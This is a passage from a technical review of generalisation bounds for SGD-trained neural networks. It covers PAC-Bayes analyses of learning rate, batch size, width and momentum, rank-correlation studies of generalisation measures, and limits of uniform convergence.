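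The first three terms in the square bracket equal four times the KL divergence of Q from a standard normal prior with the same centre. When η/B rises, the first term grows in proportion to it, and the second falls by 2d times the increase in ln(η/B). The second term falls faster than the first grows as long as d exceeds (η/(2B))·tr(VH⁻¹), which is the trace of Σ. He and colleagues assume that this condition holds because networks have so many weights. It means that the posterior variance, averaged over the weights, is below the prior's variance of 1.

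For a single weight with a standard normal prior and a posterior with the same centre and variance s², the KL divergence is ½(s² − 1 − ln s²). Raising s² from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts it from 2.95 to 1.81 nats. If all the weights in a million-weight network behave this way, the total falls by more than a million nats. But with n = 50,000, as in the CIFAR-10 training set, the bound on the generalisation gap only falls from 5.4 to 4.3. For the bound to fall below 1, each weight can contribute at most 0.1 nats, which requires a posterior variance of about half the prior's. The direction of the prediction may be right, but the bound is vacuous. He and colleagues do not calculate its value for any network.

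The derivation also centres the prior at the minimum that SGD finds. He and colleagues move this minimum to zero by a change of coordinates, which they regard as harmless, but a valid prior cannot depend on where training ends. Centring the prior at the initial weights instead adds half the squared distance from those weights to the minimum, which may increase with the learning rate.

The model also assumes that batch gradients are scattered around the gradient of the expected loss on new data, which is true only for a single pass over the data. Over many passes, they scatter around the training gradient, and the minimum depends on the training sample. If the assumption held throughout training, Q would not depend on the sample, and the analyst could use Q as the prior, which would make the KL term zero.

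### 1,600 networks on CIFAR

To test the prediction, He and colleagues trained 1,600 networks. They used two deep convolutional architectures, ResNet-110 and VGG-19, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes. For each architecture on each dataset, they tried every combination of 20 batch sizes from 16 to 320 and 20 learning rates from 0.01 to 0.20. They used no momentum, kept the learning rate constant and trained for 200 passes through the training data. Training error ended close to zero in almost every case, so differences in test accuracy mostly reflect differences in the generalisation gap.

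They measured the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if one quantity always falls when the other rises. The correlation between B/η and test accuracy was between −0.94 and −0.98 in all four combinations. They also calculated 160 correlations with either the learning rate or the batch size held fixed, and nearly all were statistically significant. The exceptions were at high η/B. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, the correlation between batch size and accuracy fell in magnitude from 0.99 at η = 0.01 to 0.57 at η = 0.20, and the learning rate had no significant correlation with accuracy at batch sizes of 32 and 48.

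The experiment cannot separate the effect of noise from that of longer training, as measured by the total learning rate ηT. With 200 passes, the number of steps T is 200n/B, so ηT equals 200n times η/B. The runs with the most noise therefore also had the largest total learning rate, about 125,000 compared with 310 for the runs with the least. Near-zero training error reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the weights can keep moving after the network has fitted its data. The networks were also judged by their highest test accuracy over the 200 passes, which favours noisy runs if their accuracy fluctuates more from pass to pass.

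Other experiments support a role for the ratio but not the claim that a higher ratio is always better. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) compared two runs with the same η/B, one at η = 0.001 and B = 128 and the other at η = 0.005 and B = 640, and found very similar learning curves. Keeping η/√B constant instead led to larger differences. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed on a plateau as long as batch size grew with the learning rate, up to batches of 8,192. Error rose when either the learning rate or the batch size was too large for the other. The same pattern did not appear on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with more varied images. On MNIST, the width experiments of Lemire Paquin and colleagues showed that test error hardly depends on batch size.

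*Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) varied the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.1 and the batch size from 64 to 1,024. Its computed optimisation-based bound fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) rose, as predicted.

### Bounds that rise with the learning rate

By contrast, the step-by-step bounds rise with the learning rate for a fixed number of steps, unless SGD also reaches regions with smaller gradients or less curvature. This includes the bound of Neu and colleagues, which consists of a trajectory term and a flatness term and uses added noise only in the proof.

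*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, published in January 2026, tests which effect is stronger. Its main experiments train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with momentum fixed at 0.9. Each setting uses six networks, each trained on a different sixth of the training images. The results exclude settings in which the networks did not reach 95% training accuracy. The generalisation gap, measured in capped cross-entropy, fell as the learning rate rose and as the batch size fell. Wang and Mao's 2022 bound, a tighter version of the one by Neu and colleagues, instead rose as the batch size fell. Its flatness term followed the gap to some extent, but its trajectory term rose with higher learning rates and smaller batches.

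The proposed remedy is an "omniscient trajectory". Before adding noise, the new proof shifts the real trajectory by an amount that may depend on the training set, the batch order and every iterate of the run. The final weights carry information about the data because different training sets lead to different weights. Shifting the weights towards their average over all training sets removes some of this information, but the bound gains a penalty term that compares the shift's effect on the training loss with its effect on the loss on new data.

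The best shift is large in flat directions and small in sharp ones. Suppose a run ends 3 units from the average in a direction with curvature 0.001 and 0.1 units from it in a direction with curvature 10. Shifting the weights to the average in the flat direction changes a quadratic loss by at most about 0.0045 and lowers the squared distance to the average from 9.01 to 0.01. The trajectory term uses this squared distance, so its square root falls by a factor of 30.

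The reduction was much greater on CIFAR-10. The trajectory term in Wang and Mao's bound was of order 1. Summing the updates before measuring their variance, so that steps in opposite directions cancel, lowered it to about 10⁻², and the shift lowered it further to about 10⁻⁸. The resulting bound was only a few per cent above the measured gap. Its trajectory term now fell with smaller batches, as the gap did, but still rose with the learning rate. The proposed explanation is that a higher learning rate makes the final weights vary more between training sets, and this outweighs the improvement in flatness. Batch size has little effect on that variation.

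The whole bound still followed the measured gap because nearly all of its value came from the penalty term, and almost none from the trajectory and flatness terms. The penalty term requires the gradient and Hessian of the loss on new data, which the experiments estimated from held-out images. The close match is therefore similar to a validation result. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* names the reliance on population gradients as its major limitation. The bound also applies only to the gap averaged over training sets.

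The MNIST experiments used a two-layer fully connected network with a standard width of 512, trained for 500 passes over the data. The new bound was again much tighter than the earlier ones, although the paper plots these results without listing their values.

Measuring flatness on the training data also proved to be a problem, because on CIFAR-10 the total curvature of the loss was orders of magnitude larger on held-out images than on training images. Using both curvatures in the older bounds made the flatness term negative, and choosing the best noise level then gave a bound of minus infinity. The second-order approximation probably fails for such large noise. With absolute values in the flatness term, the older bounds were finite but looser than without the held-out data.

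### Sharpness, learning rate and accuracy

Another difficulty with flatness is that rescaling a ReLU unit can change the Hessian H without changing any prediction. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, June 2026) therefore measures curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix G, which describes how strongly small changes in the weights affect the predicted probabilities. The measure, the trace of G⁻¹H, does not change under rescaling if G is exact, but the experiments use only an estimate of G's diagonal, so this holds only approximately.

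They trained a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST for 20 passes and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30. The table shows the results for different learning rates at B = 128, with one run per setting.

| η | MNIST sharpness | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 sharpness | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73,102 | 0.968 | 1,176,416 | 0.717 |
| 0.01 | 7,629 | 0.981 | 386,314 | 0.807 |
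| 0.05 | 168 | 0.985 | 148,640 | 0.748 |
| 0.1 | 3,668 | 0.977 | 95,287 | 0.609 |

On MNIST, the learning rate with the lowest sharpness also had the highest accuracy. On CIFAR-10, sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, while accuracy peaked at η = 0.01 and then dropped by 20 percentage points. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to a learning rate too high for training to converge. If so, the low accuracy may come from high training error, and the generalisation gap could still be small. Their tables do not list training accuracy, so they do not show whether sharpness changed with the gap.

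The theory predicts that sharpness is proportional to B/η, the ratio of batch size to learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a hundredfold increase in the learning rate reduced sharpness only twelvefold. Raising the batch size 16-fold, from 32 to 512, at η = 0.01 multiplied sharpness by 185 on MNIST and by 6 on CIFAR-10. But settings with similar ratios did have similar sharpness. On CIFAR-10, sharpness was about 128,000 at η = 0.01 and B = 32 (test accuracy 0.773) and 149,000 at η = 0.05 and B = 128 (test accuracy 0.748). These results support using the ratio to summarise batch size and learning rate, but they don't support exact proportionality.

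Ahmed and colleagues also state a PAC-Bayes bound but never evaluate it. They describe it as increasing with sharpness, but sharpness appears in the denominator of the printed formula, so the bound falls as sharpness rises. The proof also uses x as an upper bound on x − 1 − ln x, where x is the ratio of posterior to prior variance, which is wrong for any x below about 0.37. At x = 0.01, the proof gives 0.005 nats per weight instead of 1.81. The omitted logarithm is the main penalty for a narrow posterior, and η/B lowers the bound of He and colleagues through the same term.

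Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, keeps this logarithm. The posterior in this bound is a Gaussian whose covariance is H⁻¹ divided by the learning rate and the number of steps, and the prior has the same variance in every direction. Even with the best prior variance, the KL divergence is at least

(d/2)·ln(arithmetic mean of 1/λ ÷ geometric mean of 1/λ)

where the λ are the eigenvalues of H. The minimum is zero only if all directions have the same curvature. With 1.47 million weights and n = 50,000, the bound can be below 1 only if the ratio of the two means is below 1.15. If half the directions had ten times the curvature of the other half, the ratio would be 1.74, the KL divergence at least 407,000 nats and the allowed gap at least 2.0.

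This minimum depends on the learning rate only through the curvature of the region that SGD reaches. With the same number of steps and the same Hessian, a higher learning rate makes Balsubramani's posterior narrower but makes the posterior in the quadratic model wider. Two reasonable choices of Q can therefore lead to opposite predictions for the same change in learning rate.

In Balsubramani's experiments on CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet trained with batches of 8,192 ended in a sharper region and had a larger generalisation gap than one trained with batches of 128. This relationship reversed across optimisers, where Lion ended in the flattest region but had the largest gap. The estimated Hessians had negative eigenvalues at the end of every Wide-ResNet-28-2 run for which Balsubramani examined the bound, so the Gaussian posterior was undefined there.

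### Width and learning rate together

Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, looked for the amount of SGD noise that gives the best test accuracy at each width. They used fully connected networks with 128 to 1,024 units per layer, as well as convolutional and residual networks, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained 20 networks per setting, with momentum 0.9 and a constant learning rate. They also required a minimum number of passes through the data and a minimum number of steps, which reduces the confounding of noise with training time that affects the CIFAR experiment of He and colleagues.

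These experiments measure noise by ηn/(B(1 − μ)), divided by the square of a weight scale taken from the initial weights. Without batch normalisation, the best value of this normalised noise scale grew in proportion to width. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate and varying the learning rate at a fixed batch size gave nearly the same best value.

How the best η/B changes with width depends on the parameterisation, meaning how the network scales its weights. In the standard parameterisation, the variance of the initial weights shrinks as 1/width. The normalised noise scale then grows with width even if the settings do not change, so the best η/B stays constant. In the neural tangent kernel parameterisation, the initial weights have the same variance at every width, and the network divides each unit's summed input by the square root of the number of inputs. The best η/B then grows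 in proportion to width. A scheme that scales the initial weights or the learning rates of different layers differently needs its own rule.

Stability also limits the batch size, because the largest stable learning rate falls as 1/width in the standard parameterisation. For example, if the best η/B is 0.001 and the largest stable learning rate at width 256 is 0.4, batches of up to 400 can reach the best ratio. At width 1,024 the largest stable learning rate would be 0.1, so the limit would be 100. Park and colleagues point out that at some width even a batch of one example would not provide enough noise, although they did not train networks that wide.

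In their experiments, wider networks were more accurate when each width was trained at its own best noise scale. At a shared noise scale below the best one, accuracy was very similar across widths. Varying width at a single learning rate and batch size can therefore hide the benefit of width. Dziugaite and Roy, for example, used η = 0.01 and B = 100 for all their MNIST networks and found that test error hardly changed with width.

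Park and colleagues did not compute a PAC-Bayes bound, but their normalised noise scale is closely related to the ratio of posterior to prior variance, on which the KL divergence per weight depends in the Gaussian formula. If the prior has the variance of the initial weights, and curvature and gradient noise are unchanged, this ratio is proportional to the normalised noise scale in the quadratic model. Doubling the width at the best noise scale then doubles the ratio. If the ratio rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the KL divergence falls from 2.95 to 2.61 nats per weight. But the wider network has about four times as many weights, so its total KL divergence is about 3.5 times as large. The extra noise that wider networks tolerate is far too little to offset the added weights unless curvature also falls.

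### The effective learning rate

Park and colleagues divide the learning rate by 1 − μ because momentum repeats each gradient in later steps. A gradient g moves the weights by −ηg at once, then by −ημg in the next step, −ημ²g in the one after, and so on. The total is

−ηg(1 + μ + μ² + …) = −ηg/(1 − μ)

SGD with learning rate η and momentum μ has an effective learning rate of η/(1 − μ), which is 1.0 when η = 0.1 and μ = 0.9. With these values, 90% of the weight change from each gradient happens within 22 steps.

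Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, use an exact version of this relationship. In the notation of the SGD rule at the start, let yₜ = wₜ + μvₜ/(1 − μ), which is where the weights would end up if all later gradients were zero. Substituting the update rule gives

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − [η/(1 − μ)]gₜ

This is plain SGD at the effective learning rate, except that gₜ is the gradient at wₜ instead of yₜ. If the steps are small, the two points are close together and have almost the same gradient. If the gradient changes a lot within about 1/(1 − μ) steps, the equivalence fails. For example, on a quadratic loss with curvature 10, plain SGD is stable only below a learning rate of 2/10, so it diverges at 1.0. With momentum 0.9, the limit is 2(1 + μ)/10, or 0.38, so training at η = 0.1 is stable even though its effective learning rate is also 1.0.

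The next table shows the effect on a PAC-Bayes bound in one direction with curvature h = 1, gradient variance v = 1 and batch size B = 100. The stationary variance is ηv(1 + μ)/[hB(1 − μ)(2(1 + μ) − ηh)], which is exact for finite steps on a quadratic loss. The prior is normal with variance 1 and has the same centre as the posterior.

| η | μ | Effective learning rate | Posterior variance | KL (nats) |
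|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.00053 | 3.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00050 | 3.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0051 | 2.14 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0100 | 1.81 |

If a sweep raises μ from 0 to 0.9 and keeps η at 0.1, the KL divergence falls from 3.28 to 2.14 nats. Nearly all of this drop comes from the tenfold increase in the effective learning rate, η/(1 − μ). If the sweep also lowers η to 0.01, the KL divergence barely changes. A report of such a sweep therefore has to state whether it holds η or η/(1 − μ) fixed. The last two rows show that matching the effective learning rate does not always make the two methods equivalent. At an effective learning rate of 1.0, plain SGD has twice the variance of SGD with momentum, although the difference is only about 5% in a flatter direction with curvature 0.1.

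Comparing learning rates across experiments requires the same conversion. He et al. used no momentum, while the flatness study's standard setting of η = 0.01 and μ = 0.9 corresponds to a learning rate of 0.1 without momentum.

### Stability with momentum

Hardt, Recht and Singer used algorithmic stability, on which London's bounds also rely, to bound the generalisation gap of plain SGD. In 2016 they conjectured that momentum might speed up training but make generalisation worse. Later work tried to bound the gap for SGD with momentum in the same way.

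According to Lei and colleagues, Chen and co-authors proved in 2018 that on convex quadratic losses with full-batch gradients, the instability of ordinary momentum grows in proportion to the number of steps. For Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient at a point further along the current direction, their bound grew with the square of the number of steps. They expected both results to hold for all convex losses, but Attia and Koren disproved this for Nesterov momentum by constructing a smooth convex problem on which its instability grows exponentially.

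Ramezani-Kebrya, Khisti and Liang (2021), in *On the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum*, gave an example in which SGD with ordinary momentum becomes unstable over many passes. The model has one weight, and the loss on each example is a straight line with slope G or −G. Lei and colleagues give the lower limit on the instability after t steps as

(2ηG²/n) × (sum over j from 0 to t − 1 of (t − j)μʲ)

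For long runs this is close to 2G²t/n times η/(1 − μ). Plain SGD at that effective learning rate is just as unstable, because every use of the changed training example moves the weight in the opposite direction. So this case shows the effect of a high effective learning rate over many passes, not a separate harm from momentum. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also state that the instability can grow without limit under any learning-rate schedule, even one where only the first step has a non-zero learning rate. This cannot be right for a fixed μ below 1, since one gradient can move the weight by at most η/(1 − μ) times the gradient's length.

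They note that an unstable method may still generalise, because stability is sufficient but not necessary. They address the instability by using momentum only in the early steps. For smooth losses with bounded gradients, they prove that the generalisation gap then shrinks as n grows, even over several passes. In their experiments, this method had lower test error than plain SGD or constant momentum after they tuned an additional setting, how long to keep the momentum on.

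For ordinary momentum used throughout training, they prove stability on strongly convex losses only when μ is very small. With n = 60,000, η = 0.1, a maximum curvature of 1 and a minimum curvature of 1/√n, the condition quoted by Lei and colleagues requires μ below about 0.00014, whereas typical values are around 0.9.

The proof by Lei and colleagues, from May 2026, covers every μ from 0 up to but not including 1. It applies to smooth convex losses and bounds stability on average over training sets. If one of the n examples changes, the expected squared distance between the two sets of final weights is at most

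[2(1 + μ)²/(1 − μ)³ + t/((1 − μ)²n)] × (8eMη²/n) × (sum of the average training losses over the t steps)

Here M is the largest curvature, e is Euler's number, and each step uses one example, so t/n is the number of passes over the data. At the same η, momentum increases the bound on the distance by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − μ)^(3/2), which is about 32 at μ = 0.9.

Much of this increase disappears when the effective learning rate, η/(1 − μ), stays fixed. The term containing t/n then equals that of plain SGD, because the factor (1 − μ)² cancels. After 100 passes with μ = 0.9 and the same training losses, the bound on the distance is 13 times that of plain SGD at equal η, but 1.3 times at equal η/(1 − μ). Lei and colleagues recommend learning rates proportional to 1 − μ, which make the order of their bound on the error on new data independent of μ.

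This comparison holds only for small steps. At μ = 0.9, the theorem allows an effective learning rate of at most 0.025/M, compared with 0.33/M for plain SGD. The proof also requires a convex loss, which excludes networks with hidden layers. The theorem shows that momentum need not damage generalisation in simpler models, but it does not settle the 2016 conjecture for neural networks. It also does not contradict Attia and Koren, who studied full-batch gradients and the worst case instead of the average.

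None of these studies computes a PAC-Bayes bound for the same network at several values of momentum. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) trains networks by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound and varies SGD's momentum for ResNet18 at a learning rate of 0.001, but it reports test accuracy, not the bound. In its learning-rate tests, accuracy varied little as long as the learning rate was low enough for stable training.

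Such a computation could distinguish between the theories. If μ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and η falls tenfold to keep the effective learning rate fixed, the quadratic model predicts almost no change in the KL divergence. In the momentum version of the bound by Clerico and colleagues, which follows the density of the initial weights, the main term would fall by about 90% over the same number of steps.

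## Whether the bounds can rank trained networks, and proofs that limit them

The sweeps over width and learning rate compared a few networks at a time, and different bounds often moved in different directions. Even a loose bound would help in choosing between networks if it ranked them correctly, but the PAC-Bayes theorem does not guarantee that it will.

### Rank correlations across thousands of networks

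For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values for seven settings: learning rate, batch size, width, depth, optimiser, weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step) and dropout (which switches off random units during training). Repeats and a further set on SVHN brought the total above 10,000. The optimiser was Adam, RMSProp or SGD with momentum fixed at 0.9, so the study did not test the effect of varying momentum. Training stopped once cross-entropy reached 0.01. With a fixed number of passes through the data, the networks would have ended with different training losses, which alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

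To score a measure, Jiang and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of the measure with the order of the generalisation gap:

rank correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a measure that orders 75% of pairs correctly scores 0.5, and guessing scores 0 on average. The score for learning rate is the average score over all groups of three networks that differ only in learning rate. The overall score is the average of the scores for the seven settings. Pooling all the networks instead would reward a measure for getting one influential setting right. A measure that ordered networks perfectly by depth and otherwise guessed would score 0.362 on the pooled set but 0.11 overall.

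The PAC-Bayes measures use a Gaussian prior and posterior with the same standard deviation σ, so the KL divergence consists only of the distance term. Jiang and colleagues set σ to the largest noise at which the noisy network's average training error is at most 10%. They then measure flatness by 1/σ², which is low in flat regions. The sharpness measures replace random noise with the most harmful change of a given size.

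| Measure | Learning rate | Batch size | Width | Depth | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from initial weights | −0.718 | −0.317 | −0.166 | 0.526 | −0.341 |
| 1/σ² alone | 0.744 | 0.501 | 0.056 | 0.200 | 0.346 |
| PAC-Bayes, prior at initial weights | 0.042 | 0.372 | −0.142 | 0.644 | 0.066 |
| PAC-Bayes, prior at zero | 0.705 | 0.526 | −0.086 | 0.546 | 0.360 |
| 1/σ², noise scaled to each weight | 0.505 | 0.490 | 0.195 | 0.896 | 0.315 |
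| Sharpness, prior at zero | 0.716 | 0.542 | 0.185 | 0.816 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness, change scaled to each weight | 0.762 | 0.570 | 0.269 | 0.824 | 0.516 |
| Number of weights | 0 | 0 | −0.171 | −0.909 | −0.154 |
| True gap plus noise of 0.02 | 0.536 | 0.380 | 0.360 | 0.717 | 0.487 |

Centring the prior at the initial weights gave Dziugaite and Roy much lower bounds than centring it at zero, but here it gives the worst ranking of any PAC-Bayes measure in the table. This is because higher learning rates usually reduced the gap and lowered 1/σ², but increased the distance from the initial weights. These two effects nearly cancel in the combined measure, which orders only 52% of pairs correctly in the learning-rate column. On SVHN, the prior at the initial weights also does worse, averaging 0.050 compared with 0.319 for the prior at zero.

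For learning rate and batch size, simple rules of thumb score about as well as the best measures or better. Predicting that a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap scores 0.733, about the same as the best measures. Predicting that a smaller batch gives a smaller gap scores 0.652, better than any measure in the table. For width, the rule that wider is better scores only 0.171, and both PAC-Bayes measures that include a distance term rank widths slightly worse than guessing. Width is also a hard test, since even the true gap scores only 0.360 once it contains random errors of about two percentage points (last row of the table).

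How the measures rank against one another depends on when training stops. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the average for the best sharpness measure fell from 0.516 to 0.256, below the path norm's 0.345.

Two of their other measures are relevant to the step-by-step bounds. The variance of the gradients at the end of training scored above zero for all seven settings, averaging 0.292, which supports including gradient variance in a bound. But the number of steps needed to reach a cross-entropy of 0.1 had an average score of −0.279, and a score of −0.664 for batch size. Runs that needed more steps tended to have smaller gaps, whereas the step-by-step bounds grow with the number of steps if gradients and curvatures stay the same.

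Unlike Dziugaite and Roy, Jiang and colleagues did not optimise the posterior for each network, because this would have taken too much computation. They suggest that optimised bounds might correlate more strongly with the generalisation gap.

### The worst case instead of the average

An average score can hide cases in which a measure always fails, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) scored 24 measures by their worst case. They trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN using SGD with momentum 0.9 and a constant learning rate, with ten random seeds for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, width, depth, dataset and training-set size. They compared combinations that differed in only one setting. Each comparison has 100 pairs of seeds, and its sign-error is the share of pairs in which the measure changes in the opposite direction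 to the generalisation gap.

Each of the 24 measures had a sign-error of 1 in at least one comparison, meaning that it ranked the two networks in the wrong order for every pair of seeds in that comparison. Guessing would give 0.5. Judging a measure by its worst comparison is harsh, because a measure that fails in one comparison out of thousands gets the same score as one that fails in all of them. Dziugaite and colleagues treat this score as a starting point for finding where each measure fails.

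Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some norm-based bounds rose with training set size for small networks. The effects of depth and width were difficult for all the measures to predict, but some PAC-Bayes measures were right in a large fraction of comparisons. The PAC-Bayes flatness measure with noise scaled to each weight worked well when depth rose from three blocks to four, but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all of its depth failures were on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the PAC-Bayes measure with a prior at zero was wrong in only 16 width comparisons, all for the shallowest networks at the higher learning rates.

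The evidence on width is limited. Dziugaite and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to discard pairs of networks whose test errors were too close to order reliably. With 10,000 test images, this meant discarding pairs that differed by less than about two percentage points, and only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons had enough pairs left. The rule is cautious because all networks for a dataset were tested on the same images, which often makes the difference between two errors more precise than either error alone. The widest networks also had only twice as many channels as the narrowest.

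For learning rate, Dziugaite and colleagues found that norm-based measures did better than the others. Jiang and colleagues found that many norms ranked learning rates in reverse, but they tested a higher range. With the same momentum, they varied SGD's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, while Dziugaite and colleagues varied it from 0.001 to 0.01. Jiang and colleagues also pooled results from three optimisers and used dropout and weight decay.

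A separate test evaluated how well a linear function of each measure could predict the generalisation gap. Many measures had a lower worst-case error than a constant prediction, and PAC-Bayes flatness measures were among the better ones. They therefore contain some information about the gap, but not enough to rank every pair of networks correctly.

### Measures that change when test error does not

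Both studies test only whether a measure moves in the right direction. Zhang and Louis also test how far it moves when a change in training barely affects test error. They switch between SGD with momentum and Adam, change Adam's learning rate tenfold, and continue training after the network has fitted its data. They also corrupt labels or switch datasets, which should affect a measure.

The path norm, which had jumped by several orders of magnitude when Adam's learning rate changed, also kept changing after training accuracy reached 100%. On FashionMNIST it slowly declined with SGD, but with Adam it rose from about 0.01 to 1 over the run and was still rising after that point. Zhang and Louis suggest that training on cross-entropy keeps increasing the size of the outputs after the predictions have stopped changing.

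The steadier PAC-Bayes measure, which has its prior at zero, had not distinguished MNIST from CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis find that several PAC-Bayes measures computed from the weights are also insensitive to label corruption. A vacuous bound can pass the random-label control despite this insensitivity, because a limit above 1 is valid however many labels are wrong. Zhang and Louis also calculate an instability score, which is how much a measure varies among runs with nearly equal test error, after subtracting the variation between random seeds. The score is high for standard PAC-Bayes measures and path norms, and about zero for parameter counts, although parameter counts rank networks poorly.

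Another test uses networks whose predictions stay the same when all their weights are multiplied by the same positive number. For such networks, Zhang and Louis prove that a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay has a counterpart with an exponentially increasing learning rate that makes identical predictions at every step. In the simplest case, plain SGD with η = 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005 matches a run without decay whose learning rate grows by 0.01% per step. After 100,000 steps, the second run's weight vector is 148 times as long as the first's.

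Zhang and Louis list standard PAC-Bayes measures among those that grow sharply under this change. They do if σ is fixed, because the distance term then grows about 22,000-fold. But the larger weights also tolerate 148 times as much noise, so centring the prior at zero and choosing σ from a grid after training keeps ‖w‖²/σ² the same and avoids this growth.

The measure that held up best is a PAC-Bayes bound on functions instead of weights. As in Madhow and Wang's argument, its KL divergence is ln(1/f), where f is the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training labels. On two-class versions of the datasets, the bound was close to the test error, ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly, and tracked how fast error falls with more data. It also rose steadily with the number of wrong labels.

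The bound is stable because the probability f depends on the architecture and the data but not on training, so changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum does not change the bound. Zhang and Louis also estimate f with a Gaussian process, which describes the network at infinite width, so the estimate cannot show how the gap changes between finite widths. They accept these limits and use the bound as a reference point for testing other measures.

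They also address the objection that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which network training finds. They agree that a measure should change when the predictions change, and object only to large changes in the measure when predictions and test error stay nearly the same. Two networks with the same test error can make different mistakes, so equal test error does not show that a measure should stay constant.

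Zhang and Louis question even the tightest bounds, which come from compressing a trained network and storing its weights at low precision. The compressed network had a large training error, which made up most of the bound, while the KL divergence hardly changed as n grew. They conclude that such a bound mainly reflects the quality of the compression. The theorem divides the KL divergence by n, so a constant value is not a fault in itself, but it means the complexity term does not reflect how the learned network changes with more data.

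### Where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, asked whether better proofs could fix such bounds. They first trained five-layer networks on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and two norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Larger batches gave a better trend.

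The growing distance would also slow the decline of a Gaussian PAC-Bayes bound as n increases. The squared distance grows at least as fast as n^0.8, so with σ fixed, the square-root bound shrinks no faster than n^(−0.1). Going from 10,000 to 60,000 examples would then lower the bound by at most 16%, while the test error would fall by 54%.

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, a technique that requires training error to be close to true error for every network in some set at once. An analyst can tighten such a bound by shrinking the set of networks. In the extreme case, the analyst discards a fraction δ of possible training sets as untypical and keeps only the networks that training produces from the rest. The bound must still hold for every remaining network on every remaining training set, including those the network was not trained on.

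Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where the label y is +1 or −1 and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is Gaussian with variance 32/D per coordinate. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent with learning rate 1 adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the matching sum of the noise parts.

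For any input with label +1, the signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to the output. If D = 1,000n, the noise weights add a random number with a standard deviation of about 1 on a new input, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, they add about 32 because they contain that input's own noise, so the output is about 36. Reversing the sign of that input's noise, but not the label, changes the output to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets it wrong.

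The classifier therefore misclassifies every point in the reversed training set. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is as likely as the original. Discarding a quarter of all training sets can remove at most half of the pairs made up of a set and its reversal. Some pair must therefore remain in which the classifier has almost no error on new data but an error of 1 on the reversed set. A uniform bound must be at least as large as the difference between these two errors, so it is close to 1.

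Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The trained network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000, although its error on random test points was small and fell as n grew.

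Nagarajan and Kolter show that in their examples the usual PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous for the trained classifier, even though they cover only one direction of error. A stochastic predictor can still have a good bound because it is a different predictor. Suppose the prior and the posterior both fix the noise weights at zero and give the signal weights Gaussian noise with variance 0.64n. The prior has mean zero and the posterior is centred at 2nu. The KL divergence is then 4n/(1.28n), or 3.1 nats, and the stochastic predictor's error is 0.6%. This gives an excellent bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no such bound extends to the original classifier in this example.

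They conjecture that SGD on real networks also finds a simple overall boundary with many tiny irregularities around the training points, and that compression, further optimisation or added noise may smooth these out. This could explain why Dziugaite and Roy obtained informative bounds for noisy networks but not for the SGD network at their centre. The conjecture still needs testing on networks trained on images.

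The theorem covers a bound that uses SGD's trajectory only to narrow down the possible final networks, because the theorem's set already contains only those networks. It does not cover every use of the trajectory. In the linear example, processing the examples one at a time gives the same final weights, so online-to-batch conversion applies. After a fraction s of the examples, the signal in the output is about 3.95√s times the noise, and the average error over the whole run is about 3%. With n = 60,000, the bound for a randomly chosen iterate is therefore about 0.04, or less than 0.01 if it uses only the second half of the run. Nagarajan and Kolter recommend looking beyond uniform convergence, for example to algorithmic stability.

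### A learnable problem without a PAC-Bayes bound

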